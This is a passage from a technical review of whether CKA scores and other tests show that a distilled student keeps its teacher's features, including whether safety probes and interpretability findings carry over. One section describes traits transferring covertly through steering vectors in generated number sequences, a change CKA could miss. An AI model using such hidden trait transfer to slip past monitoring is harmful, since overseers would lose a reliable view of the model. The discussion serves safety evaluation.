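Bhattarai and colleagues call feature distillation alone "disastrous". When trained without labels or output matching, the BERT students got the same MRPC scores as a model that labels all 408 validation pairs equivalent, and their CoLA scores were close to chance.

A collapse like this was inevitable, because a loss on layer 6 has no gradient for anything after layer 6, so the classifier on top kept its random weights. The collapse doesn't show whether the features were any good. Freezing the student and training a new classifier on its features would test that.

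Han found the same collapse in a model with an intact output layer. Han replaced all the layers between the input and output embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random ones and retrained them to match the original model. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as a multiple of the teacher's. Agreement is the share of tokens for which the student and teacher have the same top prediction.

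| Loss | CKA with the teacher | Perplexity, relative to teacher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA only | 0.999 | about 3,000,000 | about 0 |
| Outputs only | 0.894 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 | 0.92 |

Han attributes this to rotation, which doesn't change the CKA score even though the output layer needs features in one particular orientation. A student can therefore reproduce the teacher's geometry and still have its features in the wrong orientation for the output layer.

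This is surely part of the explanation, but the experiment can't exclude other explanations. Han argues that CKA's neglect of small components isn't the cause, because a second loss, based on normalised Gram matrices, is equally insensitive to rotation. That loss is exactly 2 − 2·CKA, so it isn't independent evidence. The comparison also favoured output matching, which covered every token of each text, while the CKA loss covered only the last. When Han matched outputs on the last token alone, the student's perplexity stayed more than 700 times the teacher's.

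Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, argue that feature losses work better without output losses for image classifiers, and report accuracy gains of up to 15% over standard approaches. This need not contradict the view that feature losses need output losses beside them, because feature losses can produce good features without a working output layer, which still has to be trained.

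### Should a small student copy the small components?

A loss that neglects small components could help a student with little capacity, although we have so far treated this neglect as a defect. Such a student can't reproduce everything in the teacher's representation, and using capacity to match many minor directions may hurt its performance on the task.

Phung and colleagues make a similar argument about inputs. They expect a short representation to fill up with noise if it has to reproduce the relations between all the tokens of a text. Their CKA loss therefore includes only the most important tokens, and fewer of them for shorter representations. Their method outperformed others most clearly at the smallest sizes. This is only indirect support, because the method has several other parts and selects tokens, not directions. Dasgupta and Cohn's results also provide some support, since CKA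 helped their smallest students most, but they didn't test Procrustes.

The argument assumes that the components with the most variance are the most useful. Variance is a poor guide to usefulness, since a sentiment probe did much worse after Ding and colleagues deleted BERT's smaller components. *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?* (2025) proposes judging hidden states only by their effect on the model's output. By that criterion, the CKA and Procrustes losses both weight directions incorrectly, because they rank them by variance and ignore how later layers use them.

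When the representation loss is the only one, CKA and Procrustes have the same optimal narrow student, which keeps the teacher's largest components. When training also includes a label loss that favors a different representation, Procrustes penalizes losing the smaller of these components more than CKA does. This should help if those components matter for the task and hurt if they don't. The mixed BERT results are compatible with either possibility.

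Hidden-layer losses may also matter less in large training runs than in small experiments. *A Compute-Matched Study of Hidden Layer Distillation for LLM Pre-Training* trained students with 123 million and 735 million parameters on up to 168 billion tokens, using a Gemma 3 teacher with 3.4 billion parameters. Hidden-layer distillation did not consistently beat output matching on downstream tasks when both used the same amount of computation. Han also distilled a pretrained Qwen2.5-0.5B from its 1.5-billion-parameter relative, and found that adding a projection loss to output matching made perplexity slightly worse (20.93 instead of 20.77) in all three runs.

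### Scoring a model on its own training objective

If engineers train a student to raise its CKA with the teacher, a high CKA on the training data shows only that the training worked. The student may have learned the teacher's geometry, or it may have changed in some other way that raises the score. In Davari and colleagues' networks, for example, the score rose because the representations of one group of images moved far from the rest.

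Testing on new inputs is only a partial solution, because it can miss a failure when the inputs come from the same domain as the training texts. In a milder version of the repair experiment, Han randomised 40% of the middle layers and retrained with CKA alone. CKA was 0.998 on new texts from the training domain but 0.533 on texts from another domain. The latter rose to 0.996 once the training texts included that domain.

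CKA overlooks the teacher's small components, so training on it does little to make the student learn them. A student that lacks these components lacks them on every input, but it can still have a high CKA, even on varied new inputs. A high CKA also doesn't show that the student works. Ranking Han's three repaired models by CKA puts the useless one first and the best one last.

When students trained with different losses are compared, the one trained on CKA has an unfair advantage if the evaluation metric is also CKA, and the same applies to Procrustes. To find out which loss preserves more of the teacher's representation, researchers need a test that neither student was trained on, such as whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in the student and the teacher, or whether a linear probe on the student can still predict a property chosen in advance.

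## What a CKA score can show about a distilled model

Researchers also use CKA to judge students trained in other ways. In *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students*, Tuchinda, Pengpun and colleagues (2026) call it "a standardized way of measuring distillation fidelity". They distilled image encoders from CLIP-style models, which match images with text, and connected each encoder to a small language model that answers questions about images. Larger teachers often failed to produce better students. One student with 5.5 million parameters also had a lower CKA with a large teacher than with a medium-sized one, and Tuchinda and colleagues conclude that small students have difficulty aligning with large teachers.

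Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation*, draw a similar conclusion from a high score. They added a learned projection to the student during training and removed it afterwards. The projection improved the student's image classification even when the teacher and student had the same width. It also raised the student's CKA with the teacher, which they take to mean that the student "better learns the teacher's intrinsic feature distribution".

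In the CLIP results with the medium-sized teacher, the same student had a CKA of 0.785 on ImageNet photographs and 0.929 on the pictures in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, so a student's measured fidelity depends on the images. The scores were lower with the large teacher, at 0.684 and 0.902. A teacher that spreads its variance more evenly has a lower CKA ceiling, but without the two teachers' spectra we can't tell how much of the drop this explains.

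The link between CKA and performance is also weaker than it looks, because the comparison includes only tasks on which the large teacher produced the worse student. Tuchinda and colleagues give no CKA scores for the five other tasks, including TextVQA and RealWorldQA, on which it produced the better one. The ImageNet row seems to contain the wrong performance figures, since they match the students' average scores on the question-answering tasks.

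### From a high score to a claim about the student

Suppose a safety team has studied a teacher thoroughly and wants to rely on its findings for a distilled student. The student's CKA with the teacher is 0.97. To get from this score to a claim about the student, the team needs three inferences:

| Inference | When it fails | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| CKA is high, so the student preserves the relations between inputs | The sample is small for the number of dimensions, or broad categories dominate it | Debiased CKA on many inputs, also computed within single categories |
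| The student preserves these relations, so it preserves the teacher's features | The teacher has a few large components and many small ones | The variance recovered for each component, and probes for specific features |
| The student preserves the features, so findings about the teacher hold for the student | The features have a different orientation or scale, or the student's later layers use them differently | The teacher's probes and feature dictionaries tested on the student, and interventions on the student |

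If CKA were exactly 1, the student's representation of the tested inputs would be a rotated, shifted and rescaled copy of the teacher's, and every linear probe on the teacher would have an exact counterpart on the student. At a CKA of 0.97, the two Gram matrices still differ by about a quarter of their norm after rescaling, and the score doesn't show where they differ. A difference spread thinly over all pairs of inputs may do no harm, but in the example with 100 groups, a much smaller difference erased every item's nearest neighbours.

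Findings inferred from features can be wrong even when the CKA score is nearly perfect. Han's repaired model had a CKA of 0.999 with its teacher but couldn't predict text.

### In defence of CKA

The components that CKA neglects may not be worth keeping. Sarkar and Deka argue that compression works because a language model can lose 25,000 features of low importance with little harm. However, they define importance as mean squared activation, so a feature can count as unimportant just because its activations are small or rare. The harm wasn't negligible either, since their narrowest student had more than twice the remaining loss of their widest.

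*What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) provides better support. Kang and Kim trained three groups of image classifiers on CIFAR-100: 20 large teachers, 20 small students that learned from a teacher's outputs, and 20 small networks of the same design as the students that learned without a teacher. They took the 50 largest principal components of each network's last hidden layer and grouped those that correlated across networks into common features. The students shared 170 features with the teachers, compared with 96 for the networks trained alone. The students also used fewer features per image (about 60, compared with 71) and had fewer features that appear in only a handful of images. Kang and Kim think this pruning of rare features helps explain why distilled students classify better.

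This shows that distillation can transfer features in the large components, which CKA measures well. It can't show what happened to the smaller components, because the analysis excluded them. Rare features can also matter. Kang and Kim cite a theoretical result that when the data contain many rare cases, networks have to memorise rare patterns to generalise well. A safety team may care most about a feature active in one input out of 10,000.

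CKA is also good at finding corresponding layers. In the matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, it outperformed more flexible measures such as linear regression. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) notes that Kornblith's team did not cross-validate those measures, which may therefore have failed because they overfitted. If so, the test overstated CKA's lead, though CKA's own success rate still holds.

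A large difference in CKA between comparable models is informative too. When Tuchinda and colleagues trained one student for longer, its accuracy and its CKA with the teacher on ImageNet both rose steadily. The teacher and the inputs stayed the same, so neither the ceiling nor the choice of images can explain the rise in CKA.

On MMVP, a test of fine visual details, CKA stayed about the same while the student's score ranged from 0.36 to 1.12 times the teacher's. This is weaker evidence against CKA than it looks, because all the MMVP scores are multiples of 1/150 and the teacher's was only 8/150. The student therefore got between about 3 and 9 of 150 items right, and that variation could largely be chance.

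A sharp drop in CKA is still worth investigating. It can mean that the student has lost a large component, or only that one new direction dominates its representation.

### When broad categories dominate

The choice of inputs can hide fine-grained differences. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), a workshop paper on image models, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images. If the images come from many categories, agreement about categories dominates the score. Any two competent classifiers separate dogs from cars, so they can have a high CKA while arranging the dog images differently.

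For example, suppose half of each model's variance separates ten categories, spread evenly over nine directions. The other half separates images within categories, spread evenly over 100 directions. The two models agree perfectly about the categories, but their arrangements within each category are unrelated. With enough images,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1/9}{1/9+1/100}=0.92$$

If we then test the same two models on dogs alone, the shared part disappears and CKA falls to about 0.

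*The Re-Align Hackathon* (2026), a competition at the ICLR 2026 Workshop on Representational Alignment, asked entrants to find the 20 models with the most similar representations, as measured by CKA, and the 1,000 images that make models' representations differ most. The workshop paper *Dogs aren’t Cars* describes winning entries for both tasks. The most similar models were the ones with the lowest capacity, and the images that made representations differ most were all of dogs of various breeds.

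The paper's explanation for the first result is that small models have no room for representations of their own, so they use the ones the task requires. Alternatively, small models may concentrate their variance in a few directions that separate categories, which raises CKA scores. In either case, a small student could resemble other models because it is small and competent, even if it learned nothing specific from its teacher.

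The dog images are a worst case, since the competition rewarded entrants for finding disagreement. The paper's claim that using only dogs removes the categorical signal entirely is also too strong, because breeds are categories too. But worst cases matter for a student that has to make fine distinctions. A student that tells dogs from cars as well as its teacher does may still confuse two breeds, and a test set with hundreds of categories would barely reveal the problem.

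### Similar outputs don't guarantee similar features

To avoid these problems, we could try comparing the student's output probabilities with its teacher's instead. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) show in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that whether a close match guarantees similar features depends on how we measure the difference between outputs.

Some models, including language models, have a last layer that multiplies a representation by one vector per label, which gives each label a score called a logit. The model then converts the logits into probabilities. In a language model, the labels are tokens. If two such models have representations of the same width, give identical probabilities and use all their dimensions, their representations are equal up to an invertible linear map. This result does not settle whether nearly identical probabilities imply nearly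 equivalent representations.

Standard distillation compares the teacher's and student's probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives little weight to unlikely labels. If the teacher assigns a label a probability of one in a million and the student assigns it one in a billion, the student's logit for that label is about 6.9 lower relative to the others, but this adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence. Many such differences can together make the student's representation very different from the teacher's.

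The logit distance $d$ counts these changes in full. Its square is the squared difference between the two models' centred logits, summed over labels and averaged over inputs. If neither model ever assigns a label a probability below τ (and τ is below 1/3), then

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;d^2\;\le\;\frac{4\,(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

A small logit distance therefore always means a small KL divergence, but a small KL divergence bounds the logit distance only very weakly. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor on the right is at least 23 million.

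The logit distance, on the other hand, does limit how much the representations can differ. For representations with $m$ dimensions,

$$\text{mean canonical correlation}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

where $\mu_m$ is the variance of the teacher's logits along their $m$-th principal component, the smallest one that an $m$-dimensional representation can produce. Here the small components matter again. If one direction of the teacher's representation hardly affects the logits, $\mu_m$ is tiny and even a small logit distance guarantees little.

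Nielsen and colleagues tested the consequences on synthetic images of birds from 33 classes. Each image also had one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. They trained teachers on classes and attributes, distilled students with each kind of loss, and trained linear probes to recover the attributes. The table gives averages over five teachers with five students each. The two kinds of logit student were trained on squared and absolute differences between their logits and the teacher's.

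| Model | Accuracy on classes | Probe accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| KL student | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Logit student, absolute differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Logit student, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The KL student classified birds slightly better than its teacher, but its representation contained almost no linearly readable information about the attributes. Guessing would give 0.03. All of these models had ten-dimensional representations, so width wasn't the cause.

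The logit students did far better but still lost 17 to 20 percentage points, despite a mean canonical correlation of 0.99. The mean correlation across directions can be nearly perfect even when a particular property becomes harder to read. Nielsen and colleagues didn't compute CKA, so we don't know whether it would have distinguished between the students.

The experiments used small image models, and most of the theory requires equal widths and more labels than dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues also note that a student that copies the logits of unlikely labels may preserve the teacher's structure or just copy noise, a trade-off much like the one over small components.

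### Do findings about the teacher carry over?

The strongest evidence that probes carry over comes from students that started as the same model the probe was trained on. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, then applied them unchanged to versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. AUC here is the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. It was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by at most 0.011 on the fine-tuned versions, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 30 to 35 degrees.

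The probes' ranking of prompts carried over to the distilled models better than their decisions did. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% of the same prompts on the distilled models. A team that reuses a probe should therefore recalibrate it.

The result also concerns transfer from a base model to its distilled version, while our safety team needs transfer from teacher to student. The teacher in this experiment was R1, and each base model was the student before distillation. Tsatsos showed that a student can keep much of its earlier representation when it learns from a teacher's outputs, but did not show that it acquires the teacher's representation. A probe trained on a wide teacher can't be applied to a narrower student unless we first train a map between them.

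However, single directions can pass from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers added a steering vector, a fixed direction that changes a model's behaviour, to the teacher's activations while it generated number sequences. Students trained on these numbers learned a direction aligned with the vector. The similarity, measured by a score called EAS, exceeded 0.5 for every trait within 1,000 training steps, and even random vectors transferred. When researchers updated all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, the similarity still exceeded 0.3 for every trait.

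CKA could miss such a change completely. If the student learns the vector as the same shift on every input, centring removes the shift, so the CKA between the student before and after training is 1 even if the student has acquired a new trait.

A comparison of GPT-2 with its distilled version, DistilGPT-2, shows that distillation can affect two abilities differently. The two models have the same width, but the student has six layers instead of twelve. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) measured a mean debiased CKA of 0.921 between matched layers. They then tested two tasks for which earlier researchers had identified the circuit in GPT-2 (the set of components that carries out the task).

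The first task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with the right name. GPT-2 ranked the right name above the other one 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. No component of DistilGPT-2 had replaced the heads that copy the right name in GPT-2. The second task is to continue a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Accuracy fell only from 94.0% in GPT-2 to 87.3% in DistilGPT-2, and a head in DistilGPT-2's layer 4 had attention patterns very similar to those of a head in GPT-2's layer 9 (mean correlation 0.945).

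No single CKA score could have predicted both outcomes. The loss was also hard to detect because Faumi and Sumanathilaka computed CKA on children's stories and averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text, whereas the circuits work at particular tokens. However, the drop in CKA from 0.9998 in the early layers to 0.790 in the late ones, where GPT-2's name-copying heads are, was a warning sign. Without a six-layer model trained from scratch for comparison, we can't tell whether distillation failed to pass on the circuit or six layers are too few for it.

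Faumi and Sumanathilaka also applied sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 to the student. In the middle and late layers, their measure of feature survival, based on the correlation between each feature's activity in the two models, was about 0.53. The features were also about half as active as in the teacher. An autoencoder trained on the teacher detects each feature along a particular direction, so these results don't necessarily mean that the student lost half of the teacher's features. A perfect but rotated copy of the teacher would score poorly on this test even though its CKA with the teacher would be 1.

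In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) studied the same two models and larger pairs. They found that students keep the teacher's broad behaviour but reorganise, compress and discard parts of its computation. The students often depended more heavily on a few components than the teachers did. A safety finding about how the teacher produces a behaviour may therefore be false of a student with the same behaviour.

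Evidence about narrower students is scarce. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distilled a single network layer into layers of equal or smaller width and searched for student neurons that matched the teacher's. In the equal-width student, many neurons matched the teacher's perfectly in their output weights but less well in their input weights. A narrower student, with 2,560 neurons, had fewer close matches, and none were exact.

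### A procedure for checking a student

Our safety team can learn much more by combining CKA with other tests, starting with the teacher's spectrum. From the spectrum, the team can calculate the highest CKA score possible with any given number of dimensions, and therefore the fewest dimensions that could explain the student's score.

The team should then compute CKA on inputs not used in training, using the debiased version because Murphy and colleagues showed that plain CKA can be high for random data. It should use many more inputs than the models have dimensions, and repeat the test on a second sample to see how much the score varies. It should also compute CKA within narrow categories, such as dogs or medical questions, so that broad distinctions can't dominate the score.

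Interpreting a CKA score requires a baseline. One baseline is the teacher's CKA with a second teacher trained from another random seed, which shows how similar two full-sized models are. However, seed differences can also hide a real loss, as they did in Ding and colleagues' deletion test. Another baseline is the teacher's CKA with a student of the same design trained without the teacher, which shows how much of the score comes from the task alone. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, distilled image classifiers had a higher CKA with the teacher than label-trained ones did, particularly when training data were scarce. Distilled language models often had a lower CKA with the teacher than label-trained ones did, even though distillation improved their predictions when data were scarce. A high CKA in a distilled language model is therefore not necessarily a result of distillation.

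Next, the team should compute NBS or the Procrustes distance, which give more weight to small components than CKA does, and measure how well the student predicts the teacher's scores on each principal component. The team should fit this prediction on one set of inputs and test it on another. With 1,000 inputs, an unrelated 500-dimensional student would appear to explain about half of the variance of every component if tested on the inputs used for fitting. If several components have almost equal variances, the team should assess them together, because their individual directions are arbitrary. Regression and NBS complement each other because a regression can fully recover a component that the student has shrunk to almost nothing, while NBS reflects the shrinkage.

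Probes can test whether the student still encodes the properties that matter to the team. The team should choose specific properties in advance, because a broad property can remain detectable even after the student loses many features. It should train new probes on the student to test whether the information is there, and apply the teacher's probes directly only if it wants to reuse them and the models' widths match. A text-only classifier is a useful control. One reached an AUC of 0.73 on the prompts that Tsatsos used for training and cross-validation, so a probe may partly be detecting wording.

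A successful probe doesn't show that the student uses the information, so the last test is to replace part of the student's activations on one input with those from another and check whether the output changes as it does in the teacher. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) combines interventions with CKA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student. It compares the CKA of matched attention heads with that of unmatched heads, and uses interventions to check whether the student's heads have the same order of importance as the teacher's. Before distillation, the rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.18.

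Another intervention, called stitching, feeds the output of the student's early layers into the teacher's later layers through a trained map. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, warn that stitching can succeed even when two networks rely on different cues in an image. They therefore train the map on artificial images that get nearly the same response from the first network as real ones do. If the second network responds differently to the artificial images, the stitched model does worse on real images, which reveals the mismatch.

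The table shows the results of the procedure for the teacher with two poles and 100 groups. The one-dimensional student keeps only the pole and has a CKA of 0.995 with this teacher.

| Check | Result | Does it expose the loss of the groups? |
|---|---|---|
| CKA ceiling for one dimension | 0.995 | No, but it shows that one dimension is enough for this score |
| Debiased CKA on all 1,000 items | 0.996 | No |
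| CKA on the items at one pole | undefined, because the student puts them all at the same point | Yes |
| CKA of a second teacher with the same poles but 100 unrelated groups | 0.991 | No, the student looks closer to the teacher than the second teacher does |
| CKA of an undistilled student that learned only the pole | 0.995 | No, but it shows that the score needn't come from distillation |
| NBS | 0.71 | Partly, it shows that something is missing |
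| Variance recovered per component | 100% of the first, 0% of the other 99 | Yes |
| Probe for the pole | 100% for both models | No |
| Probe for the group | 100% for the teacher, 1% for the student | Yes |
| Swapping the representations of two items from the same pole but different groups | the student's output never changes | Yes, if the teacher's output does change |

NBS can't identify what is missing, because the student that keeps all the groups and drops the pole also scores 0.71. The probes identify it only if someone tests for the groups. Only the swap shows whether losing the groups matters for behaviour. If the teacher's later layers don't use the groups, the swap doesn't change the teacher's output.
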